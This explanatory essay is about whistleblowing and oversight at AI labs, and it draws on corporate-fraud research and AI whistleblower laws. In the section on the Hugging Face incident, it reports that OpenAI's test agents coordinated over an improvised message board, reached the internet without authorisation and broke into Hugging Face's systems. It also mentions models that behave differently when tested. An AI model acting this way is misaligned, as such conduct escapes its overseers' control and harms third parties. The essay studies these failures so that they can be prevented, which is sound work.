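On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. They asked the labs for four things in the letter, which VentureBeat reprinted in full:

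- Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity.
- To give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- To support "a culture of open criticism", as long as employees protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

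The signatories argued that existing whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release usually can't name a law that the release would break.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept because an employee would have to judge when the other channels had failed, and someone who has lost an argument may easily think the channels failed. But without something like it, a lab could ignore a warning and then punish anyone who took it further.

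Platformer complained that the signatories offered few details about what OpenAI had done wrong. Confidentiality agreements may have prevented them from saying more, or they may have been worried about where the industry was heading and had no particular incident to describe. Kokotajlo was a little more specific that August, telling Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on AI's risks. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what researchers could publish. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left in May, warned in an exit note quoted by Fortune (2024) that technology companies can weaken critics by dividing them, though she added that many people at OpenAI were still working on these issues.

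Members of Congress took up the complaints. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether it followed the same rule. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan cited the insiders' warnings in a separate letter to Altman.

### Dissent in public

By 2026 some employees were willing to criticise their labs publicly, under their own names, while still working there. The best-known episode began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'*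 (2026).

Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), but he did not accuse either company of faking it. He said researchers could see the hazards clearly and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

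Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He posted this about seven weeks before Anthropic filed to go public, when a cautious employee with shares might have kept quiet.

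Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that researchers would have time to build safeguards. Stratechery's *Hugging Face* called his proposal unrealistic and suggested that it was mostly about political control of AI. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also backed a petition for "pacing the frontier", Curi reports.

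A chief executive can repeat his critics' warning without doing what they want, as Amodei did in his essay. Asking every lab to slow down requires little of Anthropic unless the others agree, while slowing down alone could lose it customers and staff. He may sincerely believe that only a joint slowdown would make anyone safer. After Anthropic's stock market debut, he said that fast development and safety did not necessarily conflict, and promised not to speed up training or deployment until the company was confident enough in its models' safety.

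In November, Axios interviewed more than 20 people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI and reported that many employees at the two labs no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* describes a split between researchers and executives over how fast to go. Some experts were convinced that people could keep control of much more capable models, while others wanted to pause training. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

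High pay can make these employees more powerful as well as more cautious. A lab cannot easily replace its best researchers, and those who are already rich can afford to lose their jobs. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from opposing regulation towards working with state lawmakers. One of the company's investors told her that chief executives had to take safety seriously to keep their best people. Junior staff, who have less money and bargaining power, may find it harder to speak up.

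### Noticing a danger and carrying on

Owning shares in an AI lab did not stop Hubinger and at least some of the people who backed the petition from believing that AI is dangerous.

It could still be right about many of their colleagues. People choose whether to sign a petition or talk to a journalist, so neither the 1,000 supporters nor the people Axios interviewed are a random sample. An employee who sees no danger has no reason to resign in protest, so outsiders are unlikely to hear from them. An anonymous survey of all staff about particular models, run by someone outside the company, would be much better evidence.

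The dissenters were also mostly worried about future models and the race to build them. A person can believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still fail to notice that something is wrong with this week's test. That belief causes an employee little trouble from day to day, but noticing a problem with a test might mean stopping a colleague's experiment, missing a deadline or arguing with a manager.

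Self-interest can also affect what people believe about whether they should stop their work. Suppose a researcher accepts that their work is dangerous but thinks a less careful lab would do it if they resigned. That belief lets them keep their job and shares without thinking worse of themselves. The argument might be correct, and it is popular among people who have thought hard about the subject. But it is difficult to disprove, and people in the experiments on negotiators and advisers favoured their own side when the evidence was unclear. One test would be whether people who know the industry well but have no financial stake in it find the argument equally convincing.

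If Coxon described his colleagues accurately, the main problem at the labs is that staff knowingly accept risks. Making them more observant would then do little good, though those who already see the hazard could still threaten to resign together. OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a lab sometimes stops when its staff find a problem.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

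On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three members of its safety staff for mishandling sensitive information. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

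Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, also gives Wang's account. OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. Wang said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni, who had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

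The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of the Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site, or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They feared OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access, and wrote that current employees were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the firings of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but it did not publish the details.

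Outsiders can't tell who is right. A lab has real secrets to protect, and employers often have good reasons not to discuss former staff. The three also chose which facts to make public. Wang's explanation, for example, doesn't make clear whether she read the executive's email after she stopped needing it for her work. But two of the three knew a lot about an embarrassing safety failure, and it is hard to defend yourself against an accusation your employer won't put in writing. OpenAI could strengthen its case by letting an independent reviewer see the evidence and compare these cases with how the company has treated similar breaches by people who did not work on safety.

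A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher. According to Aschenbrenner, whose account thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, the company's stated reason was that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers, after removing anything he thought sensitive. He had earlier annoyed managers by sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. In both disputes, the company said it was enforcing rules about information, while employees said they had been doing ordinary safety work with outsiders.

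Whatever the truth about the October firings, they could discourage other employees from helping outside investigators. Employees know that colleagues who worked closely with investigators lost their jobs, but they don't know exactly which rule those colleagues broke, so the safest response is to tell investigators as little as possible. Dismissal also normally stops an employee's remaining shares from vesting, so it can be very expensive even without the old exit agreements. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), twenty Democratic members of the House later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause in place until there was independent oversight.

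### The Hugging Face incident as staff saw it

The break-in at Hugging Face tested whether people at OpenAI could notice a specific warning sign and report it to someone who would act on it. Many OpenAI employees worried about AI models escaping human control. Over about eight weeks, some of them saw parts of such an escape, but nobody connected these observations until after the damage was done.

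The table follows OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with details from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Did not make its importance clear to the leaders who would later need it |
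| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the message board | Decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Heavy use by the agents had crashed an internal server | Repaired the server and restarted tests within days |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced the day before that someone had broken into its systems | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
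| 19 July | Another security alert pointed to unusual activity | Investigated, and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The investigation connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, and made a public announcement the next day |

According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board and did not understand the significance of agents communicating. But one team had seen the board in May, and other staff had traced an alert to it just eight days before the incident.

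On the same day in August, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the accompanying blog post that they "should have". The second wording is an admission of fault, and it seems fairer. Staff had noticed the signs at the time and had correctly traced the activity to its source on 27 June, so this judgment doesn't rely only on hindsight.

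It is less certain how much difference better monitoring would have made. OpenAI estimates that its software for checking models' written reasoning, which was off during these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But this estimate is for the version OpenAI was using in August, after its investigators knew what to look for. The version available in June might have done worse.

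### Blindness, misjudgement or poor communication?

Poor communication and a serious misjudgement on 27 June best explain most of the failure. Several groups each had some of the evidence, but the people who decided what to do on 5 July lacked the most important parts.

Three teams can each reasonably let a test continue when one person with all their information would stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that agents are seriously out of control in 1% of tests, and that three different signs are each five times as likely in those tests as in the others. A team that sees one sign should think there is about a 5% chance of serious trouble. Someone who sees all three should put the chance at about 56%, if the signs are independent. The signs at OpenAI had a common cause, so combining them would have added less evidence than in this example.

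The 27 June decision is harder to excuse, since the staff on call already knew the agents were behaving in ways nobody had authorised. If they had traced the alert to a human intruder, they would presumably have shut that person out at once. But the test was meant to measure how well the models could hack, and hacking looks normal in such a test, much as damaged O-rings came to look normal at NASA. The staff should have asked whether the agents were still confined to the test, but they may instead have been asking whether the agents' behaviour was surprising for a hacking test.

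Motivated blindness may also have played a part. Stopping a test takes time and annoys colleagues, and one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later released. The staff on call therefore had a reason to decide that the alert was unimportant, but so does anyone who answers alerts at a busy company. No evidence has emerged that it affected their decision. The message of 17 July suggests that the people who wrote to Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI's quick announcement on 21 July is weaker evidence of good faith, because Hugging Face was investigating and might soon have identified OpenAI anyway.

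Almost everything known about the early decisions comes from OpenAI, and it is more comfortable for a company to blame poor communication than reluctance to stop a test. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their inquiry did not cover the signs staff had missed in May, June and early July. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) raised the possibility that OpenAI had limited the independent audit. OpenAI has said it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

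Legal action may produce better evidence. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states had earlier told the company to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A message from 27 June that mentioned a deadline would make motivated blindness, or knowing acceptance of the risk, much more likely. So would proof that someone had raised the alarm in May and a manager had told them to leave it alone.

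Axios reports that in the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests. This makes it less likely that the problem was only a few careless people at OpenAI. But it doesn't help much in deciding whether the cause was commercial pressure or inexperience with such capable models, because the labs share both.

### What OpenAI changed

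After the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Automated alerts now go to both researchers and security engineers. OpenAI also requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

These rules fit the failures well. A team that saw a message board today would have a clearer duty to report it, and both security engineers and people who study how models misbehave would hear about it. Staff must also now stop a run if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. On 27 June, they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to continue, which they couldn't have done because the alert was real.

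But the 30-minute rule covers only the most severe alerts, so someone still has to decide what counts as severe. Staff who think that hacking is normal in a hacking test could make the same mistake when they set that threshold. If most alerts turn out to be false, they will also be under pressure to raise it. OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown, so that the decision doesn't depend on people who may be tired or hurried at the time, though people would still write the criteria.

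Even willing and well-organised observers may have little to notice if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently than in ordinary use.

The new rules also cover reporting inside the company. Under them, the May sighting might have reached the right people by July, but a researcher in Korbak's position would not learn from them how much he could safely tell METR.

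## Which employees report wrongdoing, and what makes them more likely to

Disputes like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals are too few and too murky to show what usually makes employees speak up. The evidence on corporate fraud is much better because thousands of employees have reported it and their lawsuits leave records. Unlike most safety problems at an AI lab, fraud is always illegal, but people who report either can lose their jobs, their shares and their friendships at work.

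### Who brings fraud to light

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed against companies in America between 1996 and 2004. They kept only large American companies and removed suits that looked frivolous, such as those settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they searched about 800 news articles to work out who first exposed it.

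In 64 cases, the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem. The other 152 cases divide as follows:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC, which regulates financial markets | 7% |
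| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

Employees exposed more of the frauds than any other group, but still only about one in six. The true share may be higher, because some journalists probably had secret tips from staff. Shareholders exposed few frauds considering how much they had to lose, and they also failed to expose the frauds at Theranos and FTX.

Analysts and short sellers mostly work from published accounts. AI labs publish no comparable figures on how their unreleased models behave, so employees probably matter more at a lab than they do in this table.

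Ten of the 27 employees who exposed these frauds hid their names. Of the 17 who did not, 14 said that their employer had responded by firing them, pushing them out or significantly changing their duties. As Dyck and colleagues point out, these people had presumably judged that speaking up was worth the risk, so those who kept quiet may have expected worse. These figures can't show what caused employees to expose fraud.

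### How much stays hidden

The same three economists later estimated how much fraud goes undetected, using the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers searched them for fraud. Before the collapse, those clients had looked no more fraudulent than other companies, so if the scrutiny uncovered more fraud among them, other companies were probably hiding a similar amount.

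If fraud came to light at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, ordinary scrutiny would catch at most a third of it, since even close scrutiny misses some. The economists' best estimate from the real data was also about a third, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%. They concluded that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The estimate is fairly convincing if Andersen's clients were typical, though it counts alleged frauds that no court ruled on.

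Nobody has made such an estimate for safety problems at AI labs, but closer scrutiny may also explain why Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar hacking soon after OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

### Do shares keep employees quiet?

In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found some evidence that equity discourages employees from reporting wrongdoing. They studied 663 companies that shareholders had sued over false financial reports between 1996 and 2011, and looked at how many stock options each had granted to ordinary staff. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it becomes more valuable as the share price rises.

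While the companies were reporting falsely, they granted staff options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% in a control group, according to a law firm's summary by Posner (2016). After the false reporting became public, their figure fell to 1.67%. Companies that had no whistleblower granted 78% more options than companies that had one. Employees at the companies without a whistleblower also held more options from earlier years, covering 6.14% of the company's shares compared with 3.47%.

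This is what we would expect if equity discourages employees from reporting wrongdoing, and Call and colleagues suspect that some managers granted options for that purpose. But the study doesn't establish cause and effect. In his published discussion of the paper, Sloan called its evidence "largely circumstantial" and wanted more research to rule out other explanations. For example, a company with a soaring share price may grant many options to attract staff, and those staff may trust its managers because of the price. The sample also contains only companies that eventually got caught.

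Even if stock options reduce reporting, the study can't show whether employees noticed the fraud and kept quiet, or whether their options made them less likely to notice it.

AI labs have an innocent reason to grant equity, since they compete for researchers, but an employee with most of their wealth in company shares has the same incentive to stay quiet whatever the reason for the grant. If the results carry over to the labs at all, the effect could be larger there, because lab employees have much more money at stake than ordinary staff at most companies.

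### Why more complaints can be a good sign

Most employees who report a problem tell someone inside the company first. Since 2002, American public companies have had to provide a confidential channel for complaints about accounting, and most accept other complaints through it too. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses data from NAVEX Global, which runs such systems, on nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 companies. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, 8% workplace safety, and less than 1% accounting.

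The number of reports a company receives depends on how many problems it has and what share of them its staff report, so a director can't conclude from many reports that a company has many problems. Suppose one company has 100 problems and its staff report 10% of them, while another has 50 and its staff report 60%. The first company receives 10 reports and the second receives 30. If managers fix every reported problem, the first company still has 90 problems and the second has 20.

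The data fit this explanation. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer serious lawsuits and smaller government fines. A company that used its reporting system substantially more than average (by one standard deviation) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less to settle them, according to *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier draft. Such companies did not have more employees going to regulators.

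That is only an association, because well-run companies may both encourage complaints and avoid lawsuits without the complaints preventing anything. The companies that used their reporting systems most were also older and more profitable. Still, the result is strong enough to reject the idea that a high number of reports is bad news in itself.

The directors of an AI lab therefore shouldn't be reassured when nobody complains. They need to know how many employees noticed something worrying and what fraction of them reported it, which they could learn from an anonymous survey. They also shouldn't judge managers by how few complaints their teams make, because the easiest way to reduce complaints is to discourage them.

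### When losing a job costs less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after their American state greatly increased unemployment benefits, which made dismissal less frightening. Violations and penalties also rose, so the additional complaints were not mostly frivolous. The effect was concentrated at firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations or weak internal controls.

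This study is stronger evidence of causation than the research on options. A factory's safety record has little influence on its state's unemployment benefits, so the benefits probably affected the complaints rather than the reverse. A state that raises benefits might also be helping workers in other ways, but that would not easily explain why the effect was strongest where employees had most to fear.

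It is also the study closest to AI safety, because the employees were reporting physical dangers rather than accounting fraud. A change in benefits could only have led them to report dangers they had already noticed, so at least some of the silence at these firms came from fear, which money reduced. Ordinary unemployment benefits would replace very little of an AI researcher's pay, though, so a lab would need some other way to make speaking up less risky.

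### Paying people who report

Under the US False Claims Act, anyone who knows that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Health-care companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees have more opportunities to win these awards. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere. Health-care companies did not face a larger share of frivolous suits. But the study compared whole industries, which differ in many ways, and its data included only 27 employee whistleblowers.

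*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses a better method to study more than 5,000 lawsuits. Three American appeals court rulings, made at different times, increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain. Each ruling bound only the lower courts in its own region, so the paper could compare how lawsuits changed there with how they changed elsewhere over the same period.

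Whistleblowers in the affected regions filed 6.9% more lawsuits. The government investigated the cases for 36.5% longer on average, which suggests it took them more seriously, and slightly more ended in settlements. The study found no sign that employees stopped raising problems inside the company first, as critics of awards had predicted they would. Judges did not make these rulings in response to changes in local fraud, so the increase in lawsuits is good evidence that larger awards cause more reporting. But the increase was modest, and it came from people who already had a chance of a large award.

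The same study tracked up to 1,168 whistleblowers, and its findings about their later lives are less bleak than those of the earlier research on 17 named employees. Retaliation was still common. In more than a third of cases, employees said the company had fired them, and they reported no retaliation in only 21%. But their later income was only about $6,500 a year lower than that of similar colleagues, and the expected award was about $140,000.

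That income figure may be too optimistic. The researchers used the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so someone who lost their salary but kept their house would seem to have lost nothing. The expected award is an average of some large payments and many cases that paid nothing. In an earlier draft, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) reported that only 30% of the cases were settled. And $140,000 would not tempt many AI researchers, since it is less than a tenth of OpenAI's average annual stock pay.

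Awards may also change how managers behave. Since 2011, the SEC has paid people who report breaches of securities law between 10% and 30% of the money collected, provided the penalties exceed $1 million. Berger and Lee studied whether this deterred accounting fraud. The programme started for all public companies at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. But 17 states already had laws that could reward people for exposing fraud at companies in which the state's pension funds had invested, so the SEC's awards were less of a change for those companies.

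Berger and Lee found that the probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the companies newly exposed to awards, relative to the others. Nobody can observe undetected fraud directly, so they used a score calculated from each company's accounts. A higher score means the accounts are more likely to contain misstatements. The comparison is reasonable evidence that awards lowered the score, but weaker evidence that they reduced fraud, because accounts can start to look more normal without becoming more accurate.

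If awards did reduce fraud, one likely reason is that managers looked harder for problems to fix them before somebody reported them. That would matter for AI labs, because most whistleblower protections help only after someone has noticed a problem. A manager who expects employees to report dangers to a regulator has less to gain from choosing not to know about them.

### What protects AI employees now

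The "Right to Warn" letter identified a gap in whistleblower law, which mostly leaves out conduct that is dangerous but legal. If managers decide to release a new model even though the lab's own tests suggest it might help people build biological weapons, an employee who warns the authorities may have no violation to report.

Newer laws and proposals fill parts of the gap:

| Source of protection | Who can use it | Does it cover dangers that are legal? |
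|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the danger is specific, substantial and potentially catastrophic |
| New York's general labour law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Yes, if the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific |
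| European Union whistleblower rules | People who learn of a breach through their work | Only where the EU's AI Act makes the danger a breach |
| The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, former employees and contractors | It would, if Congress passed it |
| Labs' own policies | Whoever the company chooses | Often, but the company enforces them |

SB 53 is the most important of these for now, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. It covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large labs must give covered employees an anonymous way to report such risks, and must pass the reports on to officers and directors at least once a quarter. This is useful because directors receive the reports by default, without having to ask.

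But the law covers few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. A product engineer who happens to see agents leaving each other messages might not qualify, because assessing such risks is not their job. The law also protects only reports made to certain people, mainly the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act. It doesn't protect reports to journalists or outside research groups such as METR.

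New York's existing labour law gives broader protection, but the RAISE Act, the state's new law on frontier AI, contains no comparable protection. Few of the labs' researchers work in New York.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can itself be a breach. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. An employee in San Francisco could use it, but would probably struggle to use European law against an American employer that fired them. Dey and colleagues note that the EU's whistleblower directive doesn't require member states to offer awards.

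A bipartisan group of senators introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law forbids the conduct. Federal protection was still a proposal in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to expand the pending bills.

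Labs can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and has a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. In the version of its main safety policy from the same month, Anthropic promised that staff could report breaches anonymously and without retaliation. These promises are worth having, but each company investigates the complaints itself and can change the rules.

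All these protections are hard to use if the employee can't prove why they lost their job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who was dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a colleague on the basis of sex, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes somewhat easier for the employees it covers. If they show that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

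### Why a share of the penalty can be worth nothing

None of the protections in the table includes a financial award. Congress could extend the SEC's whistleblower award programme to AI, but the formula for calculating awards would fail in the cases where a warning might matter most.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected from the company. If a company pays $50 million for deceiving its investors, the employee who reported it can receive between $5 million and $15 million. If a lab releases a dangerous model without breaking any law, there is no penalty, so an employee who reports it receives nothing. This is true even if the model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, which is an expected cost of $1 billion.

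The award would be small even if the lab had broken an AI law. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which does not exceed the SEC's threshold for an award. If Congress removed the threshold, the employee would receive between $100,000 and $300,000, at most a fifth of the average annual stock pay at OpenAI.

Lying to investors about safety can be securities fraud. If a lab falsely told investors that it had tested every model for a certain danger, an employee who reported this might qualify for an existing SEC award. But a lab that openly warns investors of catastrophic risks, as Anthropic did, hasn't deceived them about the existence of those risks. A report about a particular model is therefore less likely to reveal a securities violation when the lab has been candid about the general danger.

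Percentage awards are also slow to arrive, and the employees in the earlier fraud research who won tens of millions of dollars waited five to ten years. A regulator can still recover stolen money after that long, but it can't withdraw a model from use once anyone has been able to download the weights.

Dangers that break no law don't lead to fines, so a payment for reporting them would have to come from elsewhere. A fund independent of the lab could replace the shares an employee loses by making an honest report to a regulator, even if the warning turned out to be wrong. Like the higher unemployment benefits, this would reduce the cost of reporting rather than offer a prize. Someone would have to decide which reports were honest, and replacing one researcher's equity might cost millions of dollars at today's share prices.

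## Whether independent directors, risk officers and internal auditors catch more

An employee's warning does little good unless it reaches someone able to understand it and free to act on it. Companies appoint independent directors, risk officers and internal auditors partly to fill that role. Not every company has all three, so researchers can check whether those that do get into less trouble. Most of this research is about accounting, where wrongdoing leaves public records, but a few studies cover injuries and unsafe products.

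### Outside directors and accounting fraud

Beasley (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between Corporate Governance and Management Fraud*, paired 75 American companies whose managers had allegedly committed fraud with companies of similar size and industry, on the same stock exchange, that had no reported fraud. Outsiders, meaning directors who did not work for the company, held 50.4% of the board seats at the fraud companies and 64.7% at the others, a difference of about one director on boards that had six or seven members on average. Beasley published the main result in 1996. Uzun, Szewczyk and Varma (2004), in *Board Composition and Corporate Fraud*, found the same pattern in frauds from 1978 to 2001.

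Beasley generally used records of each board from before the fraud began, so the companies had not yet changed their directors in response to it. But honest managers may be more willing to appoint outsiders. Outside directors would then be a sign of a company's honesty rather than its cause, and pairing companies by size and industry does not rule this out. Most of the companies were also very small, and half the fraud companies had assets of about $11 million or less.

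*Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2003), a draft of a paper published in 2005, covered larger companies and reached a different result. It compared 159 companies that had to correct their published earnings in 2000 or 2001 with 159 similar companies that did not. The typical board was about 71% independent in both groups, and board independence had no detectable relationship with whether a company had to correct its earnings. Most boards already had a majority of independent directors by then, so adding another may have made little difference.

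Expertise did make a difference. Only 18% of the companies that corrected their earnings had an independent director with a background in accounting or finance, compared with 44% of the others. The gap remained after Agrawal and Chadha allowed for company size and past profits. If, for illustration, 4% of all companies had to correct their earnings, the rate would be about 1.7% for companies with such a director and 5.8% for those without one.

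This comparison could make boards with experts look better or worse than they are. The board data came from the last notice to shareholders before the company announced its correction, when some directors may already have known about the trouble. *More than solely reactive*, a study of audit committees, found that their members tend to leave before a misstatement becomes public. If experts notice trouble sooner and resign, the bad accounts caused the shortage of experts, which would make boards with experts look better. But an expert who finds an old error may make the company correct it, which would make boards with experts look worse.

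Financial experts on audit committees seem to help most where other governance is weak. Carcello, Hollingsworth and colleagues found in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management* (2006) that companies with otherwise weak governance manipulated their earnings less if their audit committees had financial expertise. Expertise is no guarantee, though, since Enron's audit committee had it and failed to stop the company's accounting fraud.

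At an AI lab, the closest equivalent to an accountant on the audit committee is an independent director who understands how to test models. OpenAI's safety committee has two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has the head of a drug company, who knows about testing dangerous products but is not an AI researcher. The evidence favours adding an AI specialist, but the benefit may be smaller than in accounting because AI researchers, unlike accountants, have few agreed rules to check a company against.

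### When outsiders cannot get the facts

The effect of a board is hard to isolate because companies choose their own directors. *Boards, and the Directors Who Sit on Them* (2017), a review of the research, explains that a proper test would randomly vary one feature of a board at a time. No one can do that to real companies, but a change in the law after Enron came fairly close to such a test.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and new stock exchange rules required a majority of independent directors on most boards. Some companies already complied, while others had to add independent directors. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used this difference to estimate how independent directors affected company performance. It found that they improved performance when they could easily learn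 about the company and worsened it when they could not.

In an earlier draft, Duchin and colleagues (2007) measured how hard it was for outsiders to learn about a company by looking at how many financial analysts followed it, how accurate their forecasts were and how much they disagreed. If many analysts follow a company and predict its profits well, a new director can learn a lot from published material. A typical increase in the share of outside directors (one standard deviation) raised annual profits by 1.6 cents per dollar of assets at companies that were easy to learn about, and lowered them by 2.2 cents at companies that were hard to learn about. Across all companies the two effects cancelled out, which may be why earlier researchers had found so little.

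This is better evidence of cause and effect than Beasley's, though the companies that had to change may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the same law imposed other costs on them. More importantly, Duchin and colleagues measured financial performance, and a director who delays a dangerous product may lower profits while doing what the public would want.

Even so, an AI lab seems clearly hard for outsiders to understand. No analyst publishes forecasts of how an unreleased model will behave. Directors who see only what managers bring to meetings may therefore add little, however independent they are. *The changing nature of corporate board activity* also raises the worry that directors who spend more time on fully independent committees may have fewer chances to question managers.

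A company can make it easier for its directors to get information. Armstrong's *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* examined the same rule change and concluded that companies can adjust their transparency to suit a new board. A lab could let directors read test results and incident logs directly, talk to safety staff without managers present, and hire a few technical staff of their own. None of these studies tested direct access to staff, so the case for it is an inference. But it would be inexpensive and would address the obstacle that Duchin and colleagues identified.

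### Who chose the directors

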